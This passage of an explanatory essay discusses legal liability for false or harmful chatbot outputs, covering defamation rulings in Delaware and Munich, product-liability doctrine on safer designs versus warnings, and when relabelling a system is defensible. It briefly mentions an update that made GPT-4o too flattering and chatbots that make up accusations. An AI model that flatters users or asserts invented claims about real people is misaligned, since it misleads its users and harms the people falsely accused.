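In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case on 24 July. The judge could not tell what the warnings said, how prominent they were, or whether people asking about Starbuck had seen them. The Georgia court had ruled only after both sides gathered evidence on such points. Delaware law also does not require proof that readers believed a defamatory statement.

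Starbuck says he complained to Google's legal department before any of the 22 outputs appeared. If he can prove that Google knew about these particular falsehoods, a general notice that AI makes mistakes will be a weaker defence. But at this stage the court had to assume that his allegations were true, so it has not found Google liable or decided how much a warning counts.

In Munich, two publishers complained that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results, falsely linked them to subscription scams. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The regional court, LG München I (2026), rejected this argument on 28 May. It treated the overview as Google's own statement and held that a company does not normally escape liability for a statement just because readers could disprove it through further research. The judges added that the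 feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

Google also pointed out that the disputed text no longer appeared. A newer overview included a warning not to confuse one of the names with a dubious company. The court still granted an injunction against most of the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and the court could not rule out that Google's algorithms would generate the old claims again.

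Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that the Munich court found a disclaimer insufficient. That goes beyond the judgment. The judges noted that the overview contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have led to a different argument. Google has said it will appeal.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno considers the court's theory of liability unusual. A Berlin court took a different view within days. The law firm Grünecker explains in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that the Berlin judges saw AI summaries as information from other websites, not as the search company's own commercial communication. They were deciding trademark and unfair-competition claims, so the two rulings don't conflict directly.

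A pending American case could test what happens when a false AI answer causes a large loss. The solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking more than $100 million from Google, alleging that customers cancelled contracts after an AI tool made up a claim about the company. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026.

Other disputes have ended before a court considered any warning. Browning describes how Microsoft relied on its services agreement to move a defamation claim into private arbitration. Such terms protect a company whether or not they change anyone's beliefs. In another dispute, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. He dropped the claim partly because a newer version correctly identified him as the whistleblower, and partly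 because suing was expensive and damage was hard to prove.

### Warnings and safer designs

American product-liability law gives warnings less weight when a maker could have removed the danger. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) is an influential summary of this law. Under section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

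Under comment l to that section, a maker that can reasonably adopt a safer design must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk. Some users will not see the warning, and others will not pay attention to it or bother to follow it. If no safer design is reasonably available, an adequate warning will normally be enough. This is close to the engineers' order of preference.

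The Restatement is not a statute, and state courts decide whether to follow it. The Supreme Court of Texas followed it in 1998, in Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Company v. Martinez. A mechanic had ignored a warning label against putting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded. The maker still lost, because it could have used a safer design for the edge of the tyre.

Suppose a health chatbot sometimes gives a dangerous drug dose. If the company could cheaply make it take doses from a verified database, comment l would count against relying on a disclaimer. A warning might be enough if every known remedy made the chatbot useless. The person suing would normally have to identify the better design. This is easiest when that design already exists. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o too flattering, for example, the alternative was the previous version. It is much harder if the only complaint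 is that language models make things up. The judge in the Walters case refused to treat OpenAI as negligent merely for releasing a model that it knew could make mistakes.

The law is also unsettled on when AI software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against Character.AI over Sewell Setzer's death to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. At that early stage, the judge did not decide whether a safer design was available or whether the company's notices excused the existing one. No American court appears to have applied comment l to a chatbot in a final judgment.

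In a newer lawsuit, Jacob Irwin similarly blames ChatGPT for "avoidable, design-based harms" and asks the court to order safeguards (Tech Justice Law, 2025).

Some cases are about what a company told people. Florida's attorney general, for example, sued OpenAI for deceptive practices in June 2026, according to a George Mason University article on chatbot liability (2026). A more accurate description can help a company defend against such a claim, as it can under the laws on professional titles, but it doesn't make a dangerous design safer.

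A company might worry that a court will treat a repair as an admission of fault. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits that risk. The person suing can't use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective. A court may still admit the repair as evidence that a repair was possible, if the company disputes that. The rule also covers new warnings, so it gives companies no reason to prefer a label to a repair.

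### When relabelling is defensible

The best reason to relabel a system is that its old label was misleading. If a page presents a program as a priest or suggests that a car can drive itself, an accurate description corrects the fault. The new description has to reach the people who saw the old one, and the system must not contradict it, as MyCity's chatbot did when it recommended itself for professional business advice.

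Another advantage of a label is speed. A notice can reach users while engineers are still looking for the cause of the fault, and it works best if users can learn from it which answers are wrong and where to find the right ones. But an operator can often block a topic or switch off a feature just as quickly. If a chatbot is giving dangerous drug doses, a warning is hard to justify when the operator could block questions about doses the same afternoon.

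Warnings also leave the choice to users. Someone who wants help with a rough draft may reasonably prefer an imperfect chatbot to none, and the judge in the Walters case worried that liability for every mistake would make it impossible to offer one. This defence is strongest when users understand the risk, have an alternative and bear the consequences themselves. It is weaker for children and people in crisis, and it doesn't work for people such as Walters and Starbuck, because a user can't accept the risk of a false accusation on someone else's behalf.

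A notice can also limit harm during a repair, provided it doesn't delay the repair too long. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 harmful answers a day and the repair takes 30 days. Without a notice, users act on all 300 harmful answers. If a notice helps them catch 20%, they act on 240. But if the notice also makes the problem seem less urgent and the repair takes 40 days, they act on 320, more than with no notice. Here, a delay of more than seven and a half days cancels the benefit. An operator can guard against delay by publishing a repair date with the notice, so that outsiders know when to retest the system.
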